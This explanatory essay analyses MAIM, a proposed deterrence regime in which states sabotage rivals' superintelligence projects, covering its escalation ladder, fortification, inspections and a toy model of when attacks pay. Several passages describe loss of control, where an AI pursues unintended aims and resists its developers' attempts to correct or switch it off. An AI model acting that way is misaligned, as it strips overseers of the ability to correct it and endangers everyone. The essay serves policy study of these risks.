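# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the assumption that no state will accept a rival's superintelligence monopoly

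## What is a superintelligence monopoly, and why would anyone try to deter one?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which any government that tries to gain sole control of superintelligent AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, introduced the idea. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. Their proposal depends on what may be called the intolerability assumption, which is that states would rather attack a rival's superintelligence project than live with its success.

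Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. Many writers use "AGI" where others would write "superintelligence", but the distinction matters because AI that can out-design every weapons laboratory on earth might threaten another country, while AI that can do an engineer's job does not obviously do so.

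One route to superintelligence is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research and design their own successors with no people involved. Research that human scientists run with the help of AI tools does not count. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes Hendrycks describing thousands of AIs doing fully automated research as the most credible path to superintelligence. He expects the process to take months, though others think it could go faster.

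Loss of control means that the state or company that built an AI system can no longer direct it. The system might pursue aims its developers never intended and resist their attempts to correct it or switch it off. In the worst cases everyone dies, including people in countries that had no part in building it.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* gives a short argument for expecting sabotage. A state that builds a superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and the security of all states if it loses control. Rivals are in danger either way, so they would probably threaten or carry out sabotage. On this argument, skilled engineers would not make rivals safe, because a state that keeps control of its superintelligence could still threaten them.

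### Two grades of advantage

The danger in the first branch depends on how large an advantage the winner gets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish two grades of advantage. In one, which they call subnuclear dominance, a state's AI makes it far stronger than its rivals in everything short of nuclear war. It might win any drone or cyber conflict, and its economy might leave the others far behind. But its rivals' nuclear weapons would still work, so even a nuclear-armed state that had lost every other kind of contest could credibly threaten to devastate an invader.

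A strategic monopoly is an AI-based advantage so large that it cancels rivals' nuclear deterrents and lets the leading state decide their fate. The leader would have to find and destroy a rival's weapons before anyone could launch them, break the chain of command that orders a launch, or shoot down nearly everything the rival launched. MIRI gives the example of a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Any of this would be very difficult technically, and a leader that mostly succeeded would still have only subnuclear dominance, because a handful of surviving warheads is enough to destroy several cities.

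The difference affects how hard a rival would fight. A government facing subnuclear dominance could lose influence, markets and perhaps some territory, but it could lose more than that by attacking a nuclear-armed state's most prized project. If it faced a strategic monopoly instead, it could lose its independence and would then have no way to bargain for it back. The distinction hardly matters for states with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally, because they have no deterrent to lose.

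### Deterrence, prevention and pre-emption

To deter someone is to dissuade them from an act by threatening a penalty. In MIRI's account, the deterrer draws a red line, a threshold that will trigger a response if crossed, and must be able to tell when the other side has crossed it. It must be impossible to commit the unwanted act without crossing the line. The threat works only if the other side believes the deterrer is able to carry it out and willing to do so even at some harm to itself. The penalty must outweigh what the other side would gain from the act. The other government must also respond to incentives, though it need not be perfectly rational. MIRI gives the example of Taiwan, where the United States tries to deter a Chinese invasion. The implicit red line is the start of a large-scale attack, and the threat is possible military intervention and severe economic damage.

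Deterrence can work in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally so that an invader would expect to be beaten back. Deterrence by punishment threatens to leave the aggressor worse off even if the act succeeds, as when governments threaten economic sanctions in response to military aggression. The same weapon can serve either purpose. A state could use a cyberattack to ruin a rival's AI training run, which is denial, or to damage the rival's power grid in retaliation for the training run, which is punishment. Strategists often consider denial more stable, provided it works, because it gives the other side less reason to retaliate against an unrelated target.

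Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the purest case of deterrence by punishment. By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear weapons, many of them hidden in submarines, to destroy the other's cities even after suffering a first strike. Neither side could stop the other's missiles, so each relied on the certainty of retaliation to deter an attack.

MAIM only partly resembles mutual assured destruction (MAD), though the Center for AI Safety's newsletter describes it as mirroring MAD. Under MAD, each side left the other's arsenal alone and threatened to retaliate if it was used. A state following MAIM would act earlier, while its rival was still building superintelligence, to keep the rival from ever having it. The newsletter allows that the threat of intervention might be enough to deter a project. If it weren't, a state would have to attack first to preserve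 the arrangement, which MAD discouraged.

Such an attack would be preventive. A preventive attack tries to stop a threat that may arise later, and the standard example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. A pre-emptive attack answers a threat that the attacker believes is imminent, as Israel did in 1967 when it struck Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai. Politicians often blur the two. The George W. Bush administration's 2002 security strategy used the word "preemptive" for attacks that most scholars would class as preventive, and writers on AI have picked up the same confusion. The distinction is also harder to apply to superintelligence than to a reactor. If an intelligence recursion could finish in months or less, the threat might be real but not yet imminent for only a very short time, and a government might have to choose between striking on weak evidence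 and striking too late.

### How attacks on AI projects entered the debate

Before MAIM was proposed, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued in *TIME* magazine in March 2023 that states should be ready to bomb datacentres. Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI and one of the first to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence, believed that if anyone built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions, everyone would die. He therefore called for governments to shut down the large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) used to train AI, cap the computing power allowed for a training run, and track every GPU sold, with no exceptions for militaries. An international agreement would keep the work from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the member states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and should fear a shooting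 war less than a breach of the moratorium.

The press reacted harshly. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical extinction more than the nuclear war his own measures might cause. Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons against anyone. He had said that the allied countries should be ready to destroy the datacentre by conventional means even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and his precedent was the strike on Osirak. His reply answers the charge that he wanted a nuclear first strike, but it concedes much of Vice's complaint, because his plan deliberately accepts a risk of nuclear war. He also conceded that most treaties bind only those who sign them, that striking a non-signatory would be extraordinary, and that he did not expect any government to adopt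 the idea.

In that reply, Yudkowsky argued that if several powers came to believe a large GPU cluster might kill their populations, they would act on the belief and should say so loudly in advance, even if the belief were false. Otherwise the cluster's owner might expect them to back down, and both sides would end up in a war neither had expected. This matters for the later debate because a deterrent depends on whether a fear moves governments to act, even if the fear is unfounded.

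In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky restated the plan with more emphasis on law. His organisation's draft treaty would move the expensive specialised chips used to train and run large AIs into a limited number of datacentres and allow their use only under international supervision. He openly includes force in the plan, but it would be predictable, and any state could avoid it by following the rules.

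In Yudkowsky's argument, a superintelligence would kill Americans whether the United States or China built it, so nobody would win a monopoly or have reason to fear one. The second proposal that shaped *Superintelligence Strategy* started from nearly the opposite view. It came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security side of relations with China. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, published that November, made 32 recommendations. The first asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to and acquiring AGI, named after the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The commission proposed multiyear federal contracts for leading AI, cloud and datacentre companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the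 top priority under the system that lets urgent defence orders be filled ahead of others.

The commissioners defined AGI as systems as good as or better than humans in all cognitive domains, and added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first part fits the ordinary meaning of AGI, but the addition describes superintelligence. A reader in Beijing could reasonably have taken the recommendation as a call for the United States to get superintelligence first. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, explained at the time that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. The recommendation doesn't mention the risk of losing control of such a system or how China might respond to the race.

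The report's significance is limited. All twelve commissioners voted for it, but the long text covered everything from Taiwan to consumer product safety, and the Commission's advice doesn't bind Congress. Still, the political mood favored the plan. When two of the commissioners discussed it with reporters in February 2025, Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) described a broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China and little interest in regulating AI companies. A year after the Commission called for an AGI race, its first priority was instead a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to the Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

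### The three strategies that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject

*Superintelligence Strategy* came out less than four months after the Commission's call and partly responds to it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang sorted existing ideas about what the United States should do into three groups and rejected all of them.

The first is a hands-off strategy. Its supporters want no government restrictions on AI developers, no limits on who may buy advanced chips, and free publication of powerful models, because they think AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not consider this a credible approach to national security. It would let terrorists and hostile states acquire hazardous capabilities, such as help with building biological weapons, and it includes no plan for a developer losing control of its AI.

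*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a voluntary moratorium would fail for lack of enforcement. The major powers would agree to halt AI development, either immediately or when tests showed that a system had crossed some threshold of danger, such as skill at hacking. But militaries want those skills, and with no way to verify that the other side had stopped, each power would suspect secret work and continue its own. This objection does not apply to Yudkowsky's plan, or at least not fully, because airstrikes would enforce his moratorium. MIRI considers his plan and MAIM related. Both assume that outsiders can detect and interrupt some stage of AI progress, and that doing so would hold back smarter-than-human systems. Under Yudkowsky's plan, a treaty coalition would intervene on everyone's behalf, whereas under MAIM a rival would act for itself.

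*Superintelligence Strategy* argues most strongly against the monopoly strategy, which it associates with the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. In its sketch, the United States would gather chips and leading researchers in a remote desert compound and race to build a superintelligence that would put it beyond challenge. Satellites would spot the compound, and missiles could reach it. The paper argues that China would not wait quietly for American terms or an American accident, so a plan meant to bring lasting security would provoke hostile measures that make everyone less safe.

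*Superintelligence Strategy* instead proposes combining deterrence through MAIM, nonproliferation (keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue actors) and competitiveness in ordinary economic and military uses of AI. The main premise of deterrence is the same as that of the case against monopoly: no state will accept a rival's monopoly on superintelligence. If China would tolerate an American superintelligence, grudgingly or because it saw no way to stop one, the desert compound might succeed and the threat of sabotage would not be credible.

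It is not obvious that every state would fight to prevent a rival's monopoly on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety observes that a superintelligence would endanger a state's rivals and directly infers that they would sabotage it, but states do not attack everything that endangers them. Under MAD, two governments lived for decades with each other's power to destroy them. A strategic monopoly would be worse, because the weaker side would have no way to counter it, and that difference may be enough to make a government fight. But governments might also doubt the danger, notice it too late, decide that war with the leading power would be worse, or trust the leading power, if it were an ally, to use its position mildly.

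## What is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and how is it meant to work?

The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) starts from the claim that a rival's superintelligence would be dangerous whether or not the rival kept control of it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add that other states can spy on a project to build superintelligence and disrupt it fairly easily, so a government that seeks a monopoly should expect them to stop it.

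### From danger to sabotage

A superintelligence that stays under control threatens other states only if it is powerful enough to matter militarily. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), an essay responding to MAIM's critics, argues that this power would come less from any single weapon than from the speed at which the leading state could invent and field new ones. Rivals can usually endure a military disadvantage, but they might never catch up with a state that had sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers.

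Hendrycks gave examples in Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), a Lawfare podcast published the same month as the paper. AI might make the oceans transparent enough to find nuclear submarines, or help design missile defences that could stop a retaliatory strike. A government could remain calm only by betting that no such breakthrough was left to find, and he doubts that governments will take that bet. Promises to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not help much either. Hendrycks and Khoja think that such a promise from the United States would not reassure Russia, for instance.

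The danger of losing control comes mainly from an intelligence recursion, in which AIs would have wide freedom to design their successors and people could not check much of what they did. Hendrycks said that OpenAI had perhaps 200 researchers and might one day run 100,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at a hundred times human speed. That would amount to 50,000 times the original workforce, though research that has to wait for experiments or scarce chips would not speed up in proportion. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even allies of the country running the recursion would have reason to worry, because an alliance would not protect them from a system that nobody controls.

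Recursion also matters to the monopoly argument. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when their AI capabilities are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the first country to fully automate its AI research could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. If they are right, recursion could produce either a monopoly or a loss of control, and a rival would have two reasons to interrupt it.

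A rival state would also have the means to sabotage an AI project. Training the most advanced AI takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily hide them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, and they think a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. Hendrycks told Frazier that China probably knows more about what American AI companies are doing than the American government does.

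*Superintelligence Strategy* draws these possibilities as a decision tree for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. China may sabotage the project. If it does not, either country may pull ahead, the leader may or may not control its recursion, and a controlled recursion may or may not produce a superweapon. Some branches end with one power crushing the other, and others end with human extinction or severe escalation. Even if the United States outpaced China and kept control of its AI, it might not obtain a superweapon. It would then have gained little power, and Beijing would still treat the attempt as a grave provocation. The paper calls extreme escalation the typical outcome but attaches no probabilities to the branches.

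According to the paper, a state seeking a monopoly on superintelligence can expect sabotage if *any* rival finds the risk unacceptable, so one capable and determined government would be enough. That makes the intolerability assumption easier to satisfy than the claim that no state will accept a monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, and they explain at length why the disadvantage would be frightening and why sabotage would be feasible. But they say much less about why that danger would lead a government to accept the risks of attacking a nuclear-armed state.

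Oscar Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* restates the argument as three premises: China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, China responds with sabotage, and the United States backs down when faced with the prospect of a world war. Delaney casts China as the saboteur for simplicity, and notes that Russia may have a stronger motive because it cannot compete in AI by other means. The original paper discusses China's expectations and capabilities at length but never properly argues that the United States would back down.

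### The escalation ladder

"Superintelligence Strategy" calls any attack on a rival's AI project a maiming attack. It ranks the possible responses from least to most severe on an escalation ladder.

The lowest rung is espionage, in which intelligence agencies would watch a rival's developers, facilities and communications to learn what it was building and how far it had got. Governments could start without accepting any theory of superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that agencies already spy on rivals' technology, and prepare ways to disrupt it, when much less is at stake.

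The next rung is covert sabotage of the project. Insiders might tamper with the training data, or hackers might degrade the training process, so that the finished AI disappoints its makers. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares this to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment equipment. Training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so engineers might blame the failure on bad luck.

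The paper also places the theft of a trained model on this rung, which is a little odd, because theft gives the thief a copy without slowing the victim down. That might satisfy a government worried only about a rival's monopoly, but it would not reduce the risk of loss of control and could increase it, since two states would then have the dangerous system.

In an overt cyberattack, the attacker stops hiding the damage. It might disable a datacentre or the power plant that supplies it, or delete the developers' code. Kinetic attacks, meaning physical strikes on datacentres or power plants, are a further escalation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect some leaders would consider such strikes if everything else failed, but they think cyberattacks would probably make them unnecessary. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the risks of an AI race, also describes them as treating physical attack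 as a last resort.

The top rung is broader hostilities. A state might attack many datacentres at once, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Until this point the attacker has mostly relied on denial, but threatening unrelated targets is punishment. The paper also mentions states climbing "existing escalation ladders", which between nuclear powers end in nuclear war. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions is more explicit, and includes assassinating leading researchers and detonating nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy electronics.

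A state that follows MAIM would use the escalation ladder partly to communicate. In Hendrycks and Khoja's account, it would begin with mild interference, say which activities would bring something worse, and escalate if its rival carried on. It would attach the severest threats to especially dangerous methods, such as a recursion, hoping to push the rival towards safer ones. A determined rival might race on anyway, but it would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If it also refused all transparency and negotiation, other governments would have good evidence of its intentions. However, the rival might take the early attacks as the start of a war.

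### Why the authors think fortification fails

A government that expected sabotage would presumably try to protect its project, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this would be prohibitively slow and expensive. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground datacentre from hypersonic missiles, so the government would have to build deep underground. They estimate that construction there would take three to five times as long as usual, adding several years, and that total costs would reach several hundred billion dollars, some of which would otherwise have bought AI chips. Engineers would also have to cool the world's largest supercomputer underground, and they would find it very hard to expand the site if the project later needed ten times as many chips.

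Even then the project would not be safe. Hackers and disloyal insiders could still reach it, and a rival could sabotage the site during the years of construction. The rival could also threaten something else the builder valued instead of attacking the site.

The paper does not show the calculations behind these figures, so they are best read as rough estimates. The delay probably matters more than the money, because a state that spends several extra years digging would fall behind a competitor that builds on the surface. But the figures are for one enormous site. Delaney suggests that the United States might keep training under attack by spreading the work across many locations, though he adds that AI computing is currently very centralised and fairly easy to sabotage.

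Hendrycks is just as doubtful about tighter security for staff and information. He told Frazier that keeping Chinese intelligence out might force American companies to dismiss their Chinese employees or require security clearances for everyone, and that they would lose much of their workforce either way. He expects security good enough to stop a superpower would take many years to achieve. He also thinks it would make the world less stable, because a rival that could no longer see into a project would have more reason to fear it.

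### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that the vulnerability of AI projects already creates a crude form of deterrence. They recommend that governments improve MAIM and maintain it deliberately, as the United States and the Soviet Union had to do with nuclear deterrence.

"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that both sides understand the escalation ladder in advance. It also recommends making each state's readiness to sabotage common knowledge, meaning that each side knows about it and knows that the other knows. A government whose datacentre is crippled should then be able to recognise a limited attack on an AI project and not mistake it for the start of a general war. The threat of sabotage only deters governments that care about the consequences, so the paper also recommends that states keep large stocks of AI chips away from extremists and rogue regimes.

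States should get better at espionage and cyberattacks against AI projects, so that they have options short of missiles. They should also build large datacentres far from cities to limit casualties from an attack, as the superpowers did with missile silos during the Cold War. Hendrycks pointed out to Frazier that location matters even for attacks that kill nobody directly, because cutting off a power plant is much more provocative if a city depends on it.

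Under MAIM, the authors want states to agree not to harden their datacentres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to limit their defences against each other's missiles. If either side had thought it could block retaliation, it might have been tempted to strike first, so each accepted that it would stay exposed. The authors consider hardening impractical, but they still see a need for an agreement because even a rumour of a fortified project could convince a rival that someone was about to gamble for dominance. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a state could deter them only by threatening missile strikes, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable.

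Inspection would help states tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not want anyone to attack a datacentre that only runs a consumer chatbot. They suggest that the threat of sabotage would give governments leverage to demand access to each other's facilities, and they cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over and photograph their territory. A more speculative idea is for an AI to inspect a datacentre's code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was creating a forbidden kind of model. A human inspector would find it harder to do this without learning trade or military secrets.

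Finally, the paper suggests joint off-switches, which would let states stop a project together. Unlike espionage and sabotage, which a government can carry out alone, inspections and joint off-switches require states to cooperate. The authors think the standoff becomes more stable as states add these cooperative measures.

These recommendations are in tension over how secure AI developers should be. As part of its nonproliferation programme, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that developers guard their models against terrorists and other rogue actors, but deterrence requires that rival powers can still see into the same companies and disrupt their work. Developers would therefore need security that could stop a terrorist group but not a foreign intelligence service. Delaney accepts this implication and lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies a supporter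 of MAIM might favour. Inspections would ease the problem by letting governments learn about projects openly, but states would have to accept weaker security until they agreed on inspections.

### How the standoff is supposed to end

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to postpone superintelligence until states can develop it in a way that their rivals will tolerate. They do not want governments to keep threatening each other's datacentres for decades. Once development is tolerable to rivals, several states would jointly supervise a slow intelligence recursion and share the benefits.

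The threat of sabotage would make it unsafe for a state to build more capable AI in secret, giving it a reason to accept inspections and reassure its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary governments are unlikely to agree to halt AI development voluntarily unless they can detect cheating and stop it. Deterrence would give them that ability, at first through espionage and sabotage and later through verification. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the more confrontational phase to last "some years". Hendrycks told Frazier that, much later, states might permit a recursion under multilateral arrangements that clearly shared the benefits.

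The last stage therefore includes the activity that MAIM is supposed to deter. Joint supervision and shared benefits would address the fear of monopoly, at least among the states in the arrangement, but would not by themselves keep the AI under control. A slow pace gives researchers more time to find and correct mistakes, but whether that time is enough depends on how hard the technical problem turns out to be.

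### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

Hendrycks told Frazier that he chose the acronym MAIM largely to allude to MAD, but that the two differ in many ways. The paper's comparison emphasizes the similarities. In both cases, one power might at first hope for a monopoly, then discover that its rivals can make the attempt too dangerous. Both also depend on each side staying vulnerable. The table compares them on the main points.

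| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side wants to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for sole control of superintelligence |
| What each side threatens | To devastate the attacker in return | To disable the project |
| When it would act | After an attack has begun | Before the project succeeds |
| Main form of deterrence | Punishment | Denial, with punishment on the highest rung |
| What each side must leave exposed | Its cities | Its AI projects and what they depend on |
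| What it must be able to do | Strike back after absorbing a first strike | Find and disrupt a project in time |
| Whether it must know who attacked | Yes, to retaliate against the right state | No, according to Hendrycks and Khoja |
| What would undermine the arrangement | Effective missile defences | Hidden or fortified AI projects |
| How long it should last | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can verify an agreement |

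Most of the other differences come from timing. Under MAIM, a state would sabotage a rival's AI project without waiting to be attacked, so it would not need a protected arsenal for striking back. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as AI "preemption" and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, though many scholars would class those efforts as preventive.

Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM does not meet the conditions of MAD, since retaliation would be less reliable than under MAD and victims might not be able to tell who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution. A government that expects someone to sabotage its project has less reason to start it, even if it would never find out who was responsible.

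This reply works for denial, because secret sabotage may well delay a project. It is less convincing for the signalling that Hendrycks and Khoja also want from the escalation ladder, because sabotage can deter developers only if they know or suspect that it is happening. If China disrupts an American training run to show that it objects to a recursion, the Americans must realise that the disruption was deliberate and have some idea who was objecting. Otherwise they may blame faulty equipment or another country and start again.

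MAIM also depends on the victim of sabotage not retaliating too severely. China might be able to disable an American datacentre but decide against it for fear of what the United States would do next. The paper says that MAIM would add to MAD without replacing it, so both governments would be making these decisions under the threat of nuclear war. That threat could restrain the victim's response, or it could deter the saboteur from acting at all.

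### Description, prediction and advice

*Superintelligence Strategy* conflates the claims that MAIM already exists, that it will emerge as AI advances, and that governments should support it. The evidence for each is quite different.

MAIM was at most half true as a description of the world in 2025, because AI projects were vulnerable but states did not yet share an expectation of sabotage. The paper calls MAIM "today's default condition" and makes a reasonable case that AI projects were open to espionage and attack. But it also says that deterrence requires states to recognise their situation, and Hendrycks made clear that they had not yet done so. He told Frazier that he was describing "where the world might be at later", and that China was not talking about such a strategy. Six months after the paper, Hendrycks and Khoja conceded that most people did not yet see building superintelligence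 as a grave escalation.

Proponents predict that this expectation will appear once leaders take superintelligence seriously. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of ways the world might handle advanced AI, is more cautious. It says that a regime based on threats of sabotage "may be a default", and that to be stable, it would need each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. States might reach such a regime by attacking one another, or by holding back because they expect attacks.

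Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If it does, he gives about a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months and, if that happens too, about a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives roughly a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. The intolerability assumption requires only the first two steps, which together have about a 42% chance. The difference, about 17%, is the chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to yield. These are one researcher's judgements, and small changes to them would change the totals considerably, but they show that one can find the fear plausible and still doubt that the outcome would be peaceful.

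The advice is that governments should make MAIM happen and keep it stable. When the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a separate advocacy organisation, promoted the paper, its head, Varun Krovi, said that policymakers must "put this strategy into action". TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion article, presented MAIM as part of a strategy for the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja defend this advice partly with the prediction. They answer critics who say that threats of sabotage could lead to war by arguing that a race to superintelligence would bring such threats anyway, and that an agreed ladder, inspections and continuing talks would make them less dangerous. This argument is persuasive only to the extent that states would turn to sabotage without encouragement. If they would not, promoting MAIM could introduce a danger that the race did not already contain.

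Prediction and advice also affect each other, because governments are more likely to expect sabotage if influential people tell them to. Hendrycks told Frazier that the main task was "socializing" the idea, so that it would be available when AI became a more urgent concern. Spreading the idea might help make the prediction come true, but would not settle whether the result was desirable. Delaney observes that this depends on how bad one thinks a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve the control problem without a slowdown, and how one values a future shared with China against one that the United States dominates. Someone who expected Chinese sabotage but preferred an American lead could instead advise the United States to harden its datacentres and promise severe retaliation against anyone who attacked them.

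## What must states believe for the threat of sabotage to be real?

The intolerability assumption leaves open which states would refuse to live with a superintelligence monopoly, and whose monopoly they would refuse. One can read it in at least three ways:

- Reading A: every state rejects any monopoly on superintelligence, its own included.
- Reading B: every state rejects every other state's monopoly.
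- Reading C: for each state that might bid for a monopoly, at least one rival is able to attack the project and would sooner do so than accept its success.

Deterrence requires only that reading C be true, because one capable saboteur is enough. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) come close to this reading when they make sabotage depend on whether "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". The saboteur need not always be the same country. China or Russia might deter the United States, and the United States might deter China.

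Hendrycks and colleagues sound closer to reading B when they write that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. If Canada would put up with an American monopoly, reading B is false, but MAIM still holds as long as China or Russia would attack. Reading B would also not be enough by itself to deter anyone, because every state could find a rival's monopoly unacceptable and still not dare to act.

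Reading A assumes much more, namely that people everywhere, including those in government, judge that nobody should hold this much power. The case for MAIM gives no reason to believe that governments share this judgement. The US-China commission's call for a race to AGI suggests that some American officials would welcome a monopoly of their own. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that accepting MAIM would lock in today's balance of power and end any hope of using AI to make the world order more liberal and democratic, a hope they think the United States may not want to give up. MIRI notes that China intends to use science and technology to match or overtake the United States, and doubts that either power would be content with potential inferiority.

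These ambitions are compatible with reading B. Suppose that two governments each rank their own monopoly first, no monopoly second and the other's monopoly last. Each will try to stop the other, and each would take a monopoly for itself if it could do so safely. A saboteur may thus have both of the motives for war that *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* raises, securing the advantages of AGI for oneself and denying them to a rival.

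In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) describes two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk to himself, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, though, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. In many disputes, people keep their word because they will have to deal with each other again. This does not work for the gunslingers, because a dead man cannot punish the one who cheated him. A state might likewise be unable to punish a rival that had gained a strategic monopoly.

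If reading A were true, a government could believe a rival's promise not to seek a monopoly, because the rival would not want one. Under reading B, the government has to assume that the rival would break the promise if it could do so safely.

### When an attack is worth its cost

For reading C to hold, some able rival must prefer attacking to waiting. A simple rule can show what its leaders would have to believe. It is only an illustration, far cruder than the published game models of an AI race. A state attacks when

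s × (p × h + q × H) > c

*s* is the chance that sabotage works. If nobody interferes, the rival has a chance *p* of gaining a monopoly it can control and a chance *q* of losing control of its AI. These outcomes would do the attacker harm *h* and *H*, respectively. The left side is the harm that the attacker expects to avoid through sabotage. The right side, *c*, is the expected harm from retaliation, with each possible response weighted by its likelihood.

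Suppose a hostile rival thinks sabotage has a 40% chance of working. Without sabotage, it sees a 30% chance of a controlled monopoly, with a harm of 100 on an arbitrary scale, and a 10% chance of loss of control, with a harm of 200. The expected harm is 30 + 20 = 50, and sabotage would reduce it by 20 on average. The rival attacks because this reduction is larger than the harm of 15 it expects from retaliation. In the table, one or two of these invented figures change at a time.

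| Case | Harm avoided | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | 0.4 × (30 + 20) = 20 | 15 | Attack |
| Friendly state (*h* = 40) | 0.4 × (12 + 20) = 12.8 | 15 | No attack |
| Hostile state with no fear of loss of control (*q* = 0) | 0.4 × (30 + 0) = 12 | 15 | No attack |
| Hostile state using covert hacking (*s* = 0.1, *c* = 2) | 0.1 × (30 + 20) = 5 | 2 | Attack |
| Hostile state using missiles (*s* = 0.7, *c* = 60) | 0.7 × (30 + 20) = 35 | 60 | No attack |

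The friendly state differs from the hostile one only in how badly it expects the winner to treat it. It is just as exposed to a loss of control, and Hendrycks and Khoja are right that an ally would have reason to worry about this. With these figures, that worry is not quite enough to make it attack. If it raised its estimate of *q* from 10% to 13%, the harm avoided would come to 15.2 and it would attack too. Nobody can measure *q*, and such a small difference in the estimate would change whether an ally attacks, so the rule is a poor guide to what any particular government will do.

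The hostile state that trusts its rival's engineers also holds back. In this example, fear of a monopoly is worth 12 and fear of a loss of control is worth 8, and only the two together justify the attack. Whether either danger would be enough on its own depends on how large *h* and *H* are, although the argument for MAIM can suggest that either would be, since it treats a rival's superintelligence as dangerous whether or not the rival controls it. Even if both are large, a government may believe in only one of the dangers. Leaders who dismiss runaway AI as science fiction would have to think the monopoly alone was worth a fight.

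The last two rows of the table show that a state may be willing to hack a project that it would never bomb. Low-risk sabotage such as hacking is therefore weak evidence that a state finds a rival's monopoly intolerable, because a government would also try it against a much smaller danger. The assumption is seriously tested only when low-risk methods have failed and the remaining ones could start a war.

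Wildeford and Delaney set two conditions for an attack. The state must know it is about to be dominated, and it must be willing to risk war. In the rule, the first condition means a confident and high estimate of *p* and *h*, and they doubt that leaders will reach the very high confidence needed. On the risk of war, they cite the 2018 nuclear posture review, in which the first Trump administration said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. That makes even an attack that fires no missiles riskier. If our hostile state rated the harm of a nuclear war at 150, a 10% chance of one would make up its whole estimate of *c*. A 14% chance would raise *c* to 21, and the state would not attack.

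The builder can also try to change these values. Wildeford and Delaney outline a strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation, which raises *c*, and hardens its AI projects against attack, which lowers *s*. It would also conceal its progress so that rivals could not judge when or where to strike. They call this strategy risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. Concealment might also raise a fearful rival's estimate of *p*.

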